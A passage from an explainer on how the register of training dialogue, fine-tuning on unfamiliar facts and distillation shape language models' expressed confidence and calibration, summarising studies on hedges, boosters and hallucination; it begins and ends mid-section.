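| Fits the other person ("Sam did") | 25.81 | 24.82 |

The model got the second row right and the first row wrong. In both rows, surprisal was about one point higher when the same person kept speaking, regardless of the words. The model seems to have learned that somebody else usually speaks next, which was true of about 80% of the turns in its training data, but very little about who would say what. Umair and colleagues suggest this imbalance as a possible explanation.

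A variant that tags every word with its speaker still assigned the second turn a lower probability when the same person continued. People do use information about who is speaking. In an earlier experiment by Lena Warnke with the same pairs of turns, listeners pressed a button when they expected the second turn to end, and their timing was better when the right person was speaking.

The model was old and small and was trained on only 28 conversations, so its failure is weak evidence about current assistants. But a model can be trained on transcripts of assured experts and tentative callers without learning which role goes with which manner. Clear labels and many examples of each role probably matter as much as the register.

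### Registers in pretraining

Fine-tuning adds a small amount of dialogue to a model already trained on a large amount of text. *Register Always Matters* studied that earlier stage, pretraining. The study used an automatic classifier to sort English web text by register, then trained a separate model on each register and on several mixtures. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

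The classifier labelled about 32 billion tokens as Spoken, a category that covers interviews and speeches. That is roughly 1% of the text under the nine main labels, and the Spoken model was trained on it about three times over to reach its quota. Interactive Discussion, which covers forum threads, had 314 billion tokens. There was no category for private conversation, which people seldom transcribe and post online. In web text, "spoken" therefore mostly means public talk, and forums are the closest match to ordinary people chatting.

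The researchers tested the models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions about science, common sense, social situations and general knowledge.

| Pretraining text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsorted web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Interactive Discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

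Forums made slightly better pretraining text than interviews and speeches, but neither kind of dialogue was especially good on its own. The Spoken model did comparatively well on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

*Register Always Matters* reports significant drops when forum and spoken text join the mix, but the drop came with the forum text, and the spoken text (interviews and speeches) made almost no difference. The best mixture combined instructions, descriptions and opinion and scored 47.5%. Adding narrative lowered that to 47.2%, and adding forum text lowered it to 46.4%. Adding spoken text as well raised the score to 46.5%.

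Even the effect of the forums is uncertain. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so adding text from one source meant using less from the others, and the forums may have done harm only by displacing better text. The researchers also trained just one model per mixture, so a difference of a tenth of a point could easily be chance.

These tests count correct answers, so they don't measure each model's confidence. A model trained on interviews could answer fewer questions correctly than one trained on encyclopedias and still be better calibrated.

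### The register finished assistants write in

Several studies have used Biber's features to identify the register a model writes in after post-training. By default, assistants write in a style closer to informational prose than to the speech of either the radio guest or the friend on the phone.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) compared human texts with texts that versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 produced from the same prompts. The models were given the first 500 words of a passage and wrote the next 500. According to a summary of the results in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "She left the room, *closing the door behind her*", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The models leaned towards a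 dense, academic style even when the passage came from fiction or a television script.

A stronger test is whether assistants can write conversation when asked for it. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) described a situation to seven open instruction-trained models, with details such as who was talking and about what, and asked for a matching text. They compared the results with human texts in five registers on Biber's 67 features.

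All seven models wrote conversation that was less involved than recordings of real British speakers. Relative to the typical difference between samples of human texts, the models were much further off in conversation than in how-to articles. Showing them up to three real conversations first helped only a little. In their dialogue, the models also overused constructions like "the friend to whom I spoke", which few people use in casual conversation.

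Bigger models weren't reliably better at this. The two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest to real conversation, ahead of two models with 70 billion. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

Post-training is the most likely source of this style, since *Do LLMs write like humans?* found larger differences from human writing in instruction-trained models than in base models. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, studied the same question by having 16 models, including some base models, continue the first 500 words of British texts of many kinds. They compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next.

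Most models' continuations shifted towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension. The researchers accounted for the fact that human texts also drifted that way, by an average of 1.5 points between their first and second parts. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best, with continuations that differed from the originals about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. The instruction-trained version failed completely on some texts, which scored around −30, compared with Biber's average of −15 for academic prose.

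Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because only the instruction-trained models were asked to keep the style and write at least 5,000 words. The base models were just given the text to continue. But without the request, the instruction-trained models tended to treat the passage as a task and summarise it or answer questions in it, which is a sign of how strongly post-training had fixed them in the assistant's role.

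The same model can write in a different style when it is given a different role. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction and again with ChatGPT's long system prompt from late 2023, which begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short instruction.

The informational style leaves speakers less room to express their own doubts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A writer who avoids "I" can't write "I think" or "I'm not sure", but can still express doubt with impersonal hedges such as "the evidence is limited".

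This suggests that some of an assistant's apparent confidence comes from writing in a register of plain statements, which people seem to take as confident. This is an inference, because these studies counted grammatical features without testing how sure the text sounded to readers. They also mostly had models continue passages or write essays, stories and articles, and a reply to a user's question might contain more "I" and "you".

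### An assistant that began with etiquette manuals

Most developers cannot easily tell how much of an assistant's manner comes from its dialogue data, because modern web text already contains a lot of chatbot writing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, avoided most of this problem by training a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions.

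To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers needed examples of instructions and replies. Existing datasets would have brought in modern knowledge and modern ideas of how a chat assistant should behave, so the developers made their own from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. This first round of fine-tuning gave talkie a register that no current assistant starts from, expert and instructive but drawn from print rather than dialogue.

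The model was still poor at following instructions. The developers wrote prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, had talkie reply, and used a modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the replies. They then trained talkie on those judgments using direct preference optimization. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In a final round of supervised fine-tuning, talkie learned from selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

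The developers acknowledge that this feedback pulled talkie away from its period. After preference training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on websites and in chatbot replies. Old cookbooks contain lists too, but the appearance of this style after preference training suggests that it came from the judge. If so, feedback meant to improve instruction-following also taught the model a style that the developers hadn't intended.

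A few rounds of preference training can therefore override the manner developers hoped to set by their choice of dialogues, though the evidence is one remark about one version of talkie. Levine and colleagues didn't measure talkie's style before and after each stage, or test its calibration or deference. They hoped to use their own period models as judges in future, which would help show how much of the change came from Claude.

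One of the replies they published also shows that a model can write in the confident manner of a reference book and still get facts wrong. Asked who was president in 1936 and which major laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three laws without hedging. It dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, but Congress passed it in 1933. The model's training text was supposed to predate 1936, but some later text had got past the filter.

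### The missing comparison

A non-exhaustive search found no study that trained matching models on broadcast and everyday dialogue and then measured their calibration or deference, though one may exist. The closest studies it found measured how often models agree with each other and where they hesitate.

In *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues*, Pilán, Prévot and colleagues (2023) compared feedback, such as "yeah", "mm hm" and "what?", in film and television subtitles and unscripted talk in eight languages. In English, such words marked about 40% to 50% of utterances in spontaneous conversation but only 10% to 20% in subtitles. Human annotators confirmed that subtitles contained less agreement and acknowledgement. They also found that subtitles contained more negative feedback, including disagreement and failures to understand, perhaps because conflict makes a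 better story.

The researchers then fine-tuned separate GPT-2 models on each kind of dialogue in each language. They adjusted the number of passes through each corpus so that every model received a similar number of training updates, a control that the INTERVIEW comparison lacked. Each model generated both sides of 100 dialogues of about 50 turns, and the researchers used a classifier to count the feedback.

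Models trained on spontaneous talk produced dialogues with much more agreement and acknowledgement than models trained on subtitles. Plain GPT-2, prompted with only a short exchange of greetings, was much closer to the subtitle models, but its dialogues contained less conflict and less negative feedback.

This is the best evidence here that the register of training dialogue changes how agreeable a model's talk is. It is weaker evidence that everyday conversation would make an assistant more compliant than scripted drama would, because most of the extra feedback may only have signalled attention, as it does in Switchboard. The experiment also didn't test whether a model that says "yeah" more often is more likely to accept a false claim or abandon a correct answer when someone objects.

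The labels are also rough. Subtitlers shorten dialogue to fit the screen, so some of the feedback missing from the subtitles may have been in the script. Two annotators who labelled the same samples agreed only moderately, and some of that uncertainty carries over to the classifier trained on such labels.

The closest study of hesitation is *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Conversational Language Competence in Data-Efficient LLMs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models from scratch on conversation, Wikipedia text or a mixture of the two, in English, French and Mandarin. The largest training sets had only about ten million words. They then tested whether each model gave a real utterance a higher probability than an altered version. Some alterations moved an "um" or "uh" to a different place, and others replaced a word like "well" with "oh".

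Models trained on conversation were clearly better at placing fillers than those trained on Wikipedia. They were also better at choosing between words like "well", "oh" and "like", which show speakers' attitudes to what they are saying. The advantage was smaller for words like "because" and "but", which writers also use. On these tests, small models trained on a modest amount of conversation did about as well as much larger models trained mainly on web text.

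Some hesitation reflects doubt, so a model that has learned where fillers belong may also have learned a little about when speakers are unsure. But the test doesn't separate "um"s that reflect doubt from the rest, or show whether a model would hesitate more over the facts it is least likely to get right.

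## How a model can copy a speaker's certainty without the speaker's knowledge

A radio guest states the capital of Mauritania without hedging because she knows it. Training a model on her words teaches it to answer without hedging and may also teach it the fact. Her tone is much the same in every answer, but the model has to learn each fact separately. A model can therefore pick up an expert's tone long before it learns what the expert knows, and it will then sound just as sure about facts it hasn't learned.

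### The argument and its history

Researchers call training on demonstrations behaviour cloning. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) warned that a demonstrator who knows more than the model will make it overconfident, and one who knows less will make it underconfident. The reasoning takes one line of algebra. If $h$ is what the speaker knows about the question, a perfect imitator gives each reply the probability

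$$p(\text{reply}\mid\text{question})=\sum_h p(h\mid\text{question})\;p(\text{reply}\mid\text{question},h)$$

Suppose the model is imitating an expert who knows the capital, and it assigns a 60% probability to Nouakchott and 40% to Nouadhibou. The expert would state either name without hedging, so the best imitation would write "The capital is Nouakchott" 60% of the time and "The capital is Nouadhibou" 40% of the time. It would never write "I'm not sure." The model's uncertainty is reflected in these probabilities, but someone who reads a single reply can't see it.

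OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the argument widely known in a lecture, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). According to The Decoder, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a web of facts and fine-tuning as practice in using it. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already has that fact, it learns to give correct answers. If the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the model has no information about *Solo*, it learns to answer without the knowledge it needs. A correct training answer can therefore teach a model to make things up, and the people who write the answers can't tell which ones will, because they don't know which facts the model has.

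In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a note written shortly after the lecture, Goldberg (2023) described what happens when a model is trained to give an answer it doesn't know. The model might memorise the question with its answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it might learn something that carries over to new questions, in which case it learns to invent answers. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. Imitation works well for tasks like summarising, where the facts are in the prompt.

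Readers of the note raised good objections. One pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models invented things less often after supervised fine-tuning than the base model did. But that test covered tasks with a supplied text, and Goldberg exempts such tasks from the argument. Another reader argued that ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so the model could learn the missing fact, as it does in pretraining. Later experiments are relevant to that objection.

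Schulman and Goldberg were discussing whether a model answers at all, not the register it answers in. Extending their claim to how sure the answer sounds is a small inference, because in both cases the model copies a habit from someone who had better grounds for it.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, experts answer 1,000 questions, get 900 right and never hedge. A model trained on dialogues from such experts knows 600 of the answers, guesses wrongly on the other 400 and never hedges either. Someone used to the experts will expect the model's unhedged answers to be right 90% of the time, but only 60% are, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

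Training on better-calibrated experts wouldn't close the gap. Suppose the experts hedged on exactly the 100 questions they get wrong, and the model learned to hedge on those too. The experts' plain statements would always be right, but the model's would be right on only 600 questions out of 900, or 67%. The gap would grow to 33 points, because the experts' hedges mark the limits of their knowledge, not the model's.

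Suppose friends talking on the phone are right 60% of the time. Out of politeness, they hedge 40% of their answers, whether or not the answers are right. A model that knows exactly as much as they do copies this habit.

| Speaker | Plain answers | Correct | Hedged answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who never hedge | 1,000 | 90% | 0 | – |
| Model trained on the experts | 1,000 | 60% | 0 | – |
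| Polite friends | 600 | 60% | 400 | 60% |
| Model trained on the friends | 600 | 60% | 400 | 60% |
| Model that hedges when it doesn't know | 600 | 100% | 400 | 0% |

The model trained on the friends sounds more modest than the one trained on the experts, but its hedges don't help a reader decide which answers to check. An overall calibration score can hide this. If a reader takes a plain answer as 90% sure and a hedged one as 50% sure, the expected calibration error is 0.30 for the model trained on the experts, 0.22 for the one trained on the friends, and 0.26 for the model in the last row, whose hedges separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The model with useless hedges therefore scores better than the one with perfect hedges. Comparing the accuracy of plain and hedged answers avoids this problem, since the difference is zero for the model trained on the friends and 100 points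 for the model in the last row.

Real friends also hedge when they are unsure, so their hedges would carry some information. But even a sincere hedge shows only what the friend didn't know. Many people are unsure of the capital of Mauritania, but a model trained on an encyclopedia has no reason to be. Copying their hedges would make the model underconfident, as *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* predicted.

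### Guest, host or both

Developers who fine-tune a model on interviews have to choose whose turns it is trained to produce. Nobody appears to have compared the options, but the way interviews work suggests how each would affect the model.

A model trained on an interview guest's turns learns the guest's certainty without the guest's knowledge, and the way producers choose guests probably makes this worse. They invite a virologist to talk about a virus and an economist to talk about inflation, so each is sure within one field and rarely has to answer outside it. The model learns all their answers in a single role, so it practises being sure about everything, even though an assistant's users don't pick their questions to suit its knowledge.

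Training on the host's turns teaches a model to ask questions, but the model can still copy certainty without knowledge, because a host's questions don't show what the host doesn't know. Interviewers often ask questions they can already answer. They skip other questions because they have done their research, and a model that copies them will skip the same questions without having done the research. The facts that hosts state before asking a question also come from notes that the model never sees.

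If developers train on both speakers in an interview, the guest's speech will dominate. Guests' turns in the NPR interviews are twice as long as hosts', so guests would account for about two-thirds of the words the model is trained to predict. Clear speaker labels could keep the two speaking styles separate, but they wouldn't give the model the guest's knowledge. Which speaker developers train on matters less in a phone call between friends, since both people ask, answer and hedge.

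### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how a model answers questions beyond its knowledge. They suspected that during fine-tuning, a model has trouble learning the right answers to unfamiliar questions, so it learns a blind guess that best fits the replies to all of them. It would then give the same guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

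Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly across the letters A to D, while in the second's they were always B or C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, the first drifted towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards half B and half C.

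The researchers then tried trivia questions with short written answers. A copy trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Another copy was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it learned to say so mainly when a question was unfamiliar. A control copy, trained with the same number of "I don't know" replies placed at random, said "I don't know" about as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones.

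This result is similar to the invented example. The copy trained on correct answers behaves like the model trained on experts, and the control copy behaves like the model trained on polite friends. Admissions of ignorance helped only when they matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge. However, the experiment used one small model and bare answers, and "I don't know" is much blunter than a hedge.

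Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the reward determines how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3 and declining to answer earned 0. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of $2p-3(1-p)$ points, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.6. Models trained this way declined more often as questions became less familiar. When declining lost 3 points, as a wrong answer did, models guessed instead. Goldberg had recommended rewards of the first kind but thought they were hard to get right.

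Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning on new facts also harms answers that the model could already give. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about simple facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

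The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give the ones it knew. Once it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. In a set that is half unknown, learning every unknown fact should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. With long training on such a set, accuracy did fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The model can learn the missing facts, but it does so slowly and loses accuracy. Stopping the training early avoided most of this loss.

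Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" raised the model's accuracy to 61.8% on the questions it chose to answer. But it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the full set right, compared with 43% before. It now declined some questions it could have answered.

Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question missing from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers, as Schulman's argument predicts. A later experiment that Gekhman co-authored points to a different cause.

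Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first reproduced the harm in newer open models. One model's accuracy on held-out familiar questions peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points once it had learned 8,000 unknown facts. They then taught models invented facts about where places are. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it equally.

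Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million facts about realistic names, but by at most 4 points after it learned a million facts about random codes. Names that were part realistic and part code reduced accuracy by an amount in between. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones stored in a similar form, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece too.

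This removes much of the support that the 2024 result had seemed to give Schulman's argument, but doesn't refute it. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often models forgot facts they had known well. Schulman's argument is about what models do with questions they could never answer, which Kang's experiment tests better. The random codes also look nothing like real names, so a model might learn to guess only when it sees a code. The practical warning still applies either way, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists further controlled studies in which unknown facts increased errors in long replies and in ordinary instruction data.

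### Teachers who know more than their students

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The teacher serves as the expert, and researchers can measure how much each model knows. Goldberg expected the student to make up answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher couldn't.

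In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 74.5% but got only 44.7% of them right. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The student was less confident than its teacher but also less accurate, so it was still overconfident by 21 points. Because the teacher was itself badly calibrated, the result shows that a student can inherit overconfidence, but not that a well-calibrated teacher would produce an overconfident student.

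*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) deals with teachers whose confidence is justified. In the training method it studies, the teacher sees helpful evidence $Z$ that the student doesn't, along with the question $X$ that both see. Let $\mu_T(X,Z)$ be the chance that the teacher's answer is correct and $\mu(X)$ the chance that the student's is. Since the evidence helps,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X]\;\ge\;\mu(X)$$

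A student that learns to match the teacher's confidence is therefore overconfident, even if the teacher is perfectly calibrated. In the invented example, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.6. The result also implies that no student could recover the teacher's confidence from the question alone, because that confidence depends partly on evidence the student never gets.

Some evidence suggests that this affects wording as well as probabilities. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the more information the researchers gave the teacher, the fewer expressions of uncertainty the student learned to use. Students trained this way became terser and more accurate on science questions and programming, but they got worse at mathematics, perhaps because the test problems differed more from those in training.

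In mathematical reasoning, words like "wait" and "maybe" may also help a model by leading it to check a step. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on their own correct solutions, written without expressions of uncertainty. One model's score on a competition exam fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

These students solve exam problems rather than imitate radio guests, so their results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about broadcasts. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that hardly anyone has tested whether a teacher's calibration passes to a smaller student.

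### Tracing stated confidence back to training text

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) traced a model's stated confidence back to the training text that may have shaped it. They wanted to know whether a model that says it is 90% sure is drawing on text about the subject or on text in which people talk about confidence. Their method, TracVC, needs open training data, so they applied it mainly to the openly documented OLMo models.

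They ask the model a question, then ask for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct. Next they search the training data for two sets of ten texts. The content-related set shares the most words with the question and answer. The confidence-related set shares the most words with the request for a probability and the figure the model gave. They search pretraining and post-training data separately.

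To estimate each text's influence, they compare gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how small changes inside the model would alter its loss on a given text. If two texts have gradients that point the same way, training on one should also make the other more likely. With $g_d$ as the gradient for a training text and $g_c$ as the gradient for the whole exchange, including the stated confidence, the influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

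$$\psi(d)=\frac{g_d\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

The researchers then pair every content-related text with every confidence-related text, which makes 100 pairs per question in each body of data, and count which has the higher score. The content-over-confidence ratio is

$$\text{ccr}=\frac{\text{pairs won by the content-related text}}{\text{pairs won by the confidence-related text}}$$

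These results cover 4,817 questions from five collections. A ratio above 1 means text about the subject tends to have more influence. The last column converts the combined ratio into a share of pairs.

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

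Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may be imitating the language of certainty without grounds for it. Texts containing the word "confidence" sometimes had a strong influence even when they were unrelated to the question. A model could learn this way to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The researchers also guess that larger models are more sensitive to style, but they had only one model of that size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

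The shares of 44% and 59% are less dramatic than the ratios. Even in OLMo2-13B, text about the subject came out ahead in more than two in five pairs. A high ratio also doesn't mean a model is well calibrated, since it could draw on relevant text and still misjudge how likely it is to be right.

The measurement also has problems. The search finds shared words, so it can miss a relevant text that uses different ones, and some texts concern both the subject and confidence. Similar gradients only estimate influence, and the researchers didn't check the estimate by retraining a model without the texts. When they recalculated the ratio without the model's stated figure, it hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the ratio depends mostly on the wording of the request and very little on how confident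 the model was.

TracVC's main limitation for studying register is that it examines confidence a model states as a number when asked. People seldom put a number on their confidence in phone calls and interviews, so a model probably learns to write "0.9" from different texts than those from which it learns to leave out "I think".

### Confidence before and after instruction tuning

If assistants copy certainty from example replies, their confidence should rise more than their knowledge during post-training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their developers' instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions, giving nine comparisons.

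Confidence rose in all nine, both in the probabilities over the answers and in the percentages the models stated. Accuracy changed much less in most of them. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, where average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

That case also shows why a rise in confidence isn't always a fault. The base model's stated confidence was far below its accuracy, and the error in its stated confidence fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Across the nine comparisons, the calibration of stated confidence improved in six and worsened in three. The calibration of the answer probabilities worsened in all nine, and in one case the error rose from 1.2% to 22.3%.

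The researchers also had each model explain each answer five times, to see whether more confident models use a narrower range of words. The five explanations became more alike in all nine comparisons, but variety within explanations sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The pattern held for one set of questions when the researchers kept only cases where both versions of the model chose the same answer and matched the explanations for length. Neither measure of variety changed consistently with calibration, so a more uniform style is not a reliable sign of a badly calibrated model.

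The copying argument predicts this rise in confidence, but other parts of post-training could also have caused it. Some of the rise in stated confidence may come from the model learning how to report a percentage when asked.

### The signals models already have

The strongest objection to this argument is that models have usable information about their own accuracy, so they don't need to copy a speaker's certainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The model answered 63.7% correctly, and it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time.

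The researchers then repeated the questions with an option not to answer. GPT-4o used it 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of when it declined than the question's difficulty or wording. To test whether confidence caused the model to answer or decline, the researchers took Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and added or subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions with the pattern subtracted and 7.0% with it added.

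So these models have such a signal and can act on it, but GPT-4o didn't do so very well. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, only about five points higher than before. With a signal that good, declining the same number of questions, starting with the least certain, should have left at least 80% of the remaining answers correct. The instructions also strongly encouraged the models to decline, telling them to be very careful and warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. Even so, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined only 4% of the time.

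Newer models can express the signal as a number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to answer trivia questions and give a confidence score for each answer. A right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 94% of the time for Claude and 96% for DeepSeek. These figures are rough because the test had only 99 questions and each model made fewer than ten mistakes. Rewording the request for confidence while keeping the answer fixed moved 4% to 9% of scores across a threshold of 0.8.

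Schulman had already allowed for such signals in his lecture, where, according to The Decoder, he thought models could tell whether they knew the answer, at least for simple questions. On this view, imitation fails to teach a model when to express doubt. A fine-tuned model may have a signal that it is guessing, but if the experts in its training data never hedged, the loss doesn't reward it for expressing doubt. Kang's trivia experiment fits this view well, since the model began to say it didn't know at the right moments once the training replies did so for questions it couldn't answer.

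Developers can also train on the signal directly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right, and trained the model to state the probe's estimate. In the quarter of cases where the original model's stated confidence had most exceeded the probe's estimate, the retrained model stayed within 0.16 of the probe on a scale from 0 to 1, while a copy trained on the original model's own statements was off by 0.59. The original model already contained the information the probe used, but training on its own confident statements did not teach it to report that information.

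## Whether certainty words track accuracy

A model with a usable signal about its own accuracy could express it with words like "probably" and "certainly". These words would help a reader only if answers with "certainly" were right more often than answers with "probably". In an early test, certainty words lowered accuracy.

### Certainty words in the prompt

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) tested GPT-3 on trivia questions followed by the first words of an answer. "What is the capital of France?" might be followed by "I think it's", "I'm certain it's" or "Wikipedia says it's", and the model completed the sentence. The study tried 50 of these openings on the same questions, taken from four datasets of up to 200 questions each.

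"Navigating the Grey Area" reports that GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly after openings that expressed doubt and 40% after openings that expressed certainty. The researchers had expected confident openings to make no difference or to help, since a model that imitates a knowledgeable speaker might give better answers. On one set of questions, GPT-3 scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". On capital cities, its accuracy ranged from 14% after "We realize it's" to 100% after many other openings.

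Certainty words made GPT-3 slightly more confident even though they lowered its accuracy. In three of the four collections, when GPT-3 answered correctly, it gave the right answer a probability two to four percentage points higher after a certainty word than after a hedge.

Results varied within each group, though. Verbs that take a claim for granted, such as "realize" and "know", accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, "It must be" did better than every hedge. The hedges included "Wikipedia says it's" and "Online says it's", which were among the best openings in two collections, perhaps because they name a source rather than because they express doubt. The question alone, with no opening, did better than all 50 openings on *Jeopardy!* and all but one on another collection. Hedges mostly reduced accuracy less than boosters did, rather than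 improving it.

The gap was also smaller in stronger models. It was 7.6 points in the GPT-3 model above, 5.3 in a later version trained to follow instructions, and 2.9 in GPT-4, which got 82.2% right after hedges and 79.3% after boosters. The smallest model was slightly more accurate after boosters.

Percentages were no more reliable than certainty words. GPT-3 was right 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's" in one collection. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt stated 70% to 90% certainty and fell when it stated 100%.

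### Who says "I'm sure" in a forum

To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues looked at the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. They counted uses of five hedges and seven boosters in its posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. People asking questions used boosters more than twice as often as people answering them, while people answering used hedges about twice as often as people asking. A model trained on these posts might therefore associate "I'm sure" with someone who needs help and "I think" with someone who has an answer.

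The first and third rows below give their totals per million words. The other two leave out the most common phrase in each group.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| All hedges | 222 | 436 |
| Hedges without "I think" | 60 | 134 |
| All boosters | 280 | 104 |
| Boosters without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

The pattern for hedges remains after this check, but the pattern for boosters, which came almost entirely from "I know", disappears. Someone asking for help may use that phrase to describe what they have already worked out, as in "I know how to open the file, but…". Of the other boosters, "I'm sure" was somewhat more common in questions and "it must be" in answers.

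The count also omits "We realize it's", the opening that did so badly on capitals. The researchers didn't train a model without the forum posts to see whether the effect went away, so the link between training text and behaviour remains an inference, as it does with TracVC.

Reading the posts gave the explanation better support. In a sample of 100 posts, people asking questions often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people answering often used "I think" to give instructions politely. Among 100 uses of "100%", only three expressed complete certainty. Far more were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". This may be why accuracy fell when the prompt claimed 100% certainty.

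If this account is right, the meaning a model gives a certainty word depends on who uses it in the training text. "I'm sure" might signal a confused user in a forum and an expert in an interview, and a model trained on both would have to use the context to tell them apart.

### Certainty words in statements of fact

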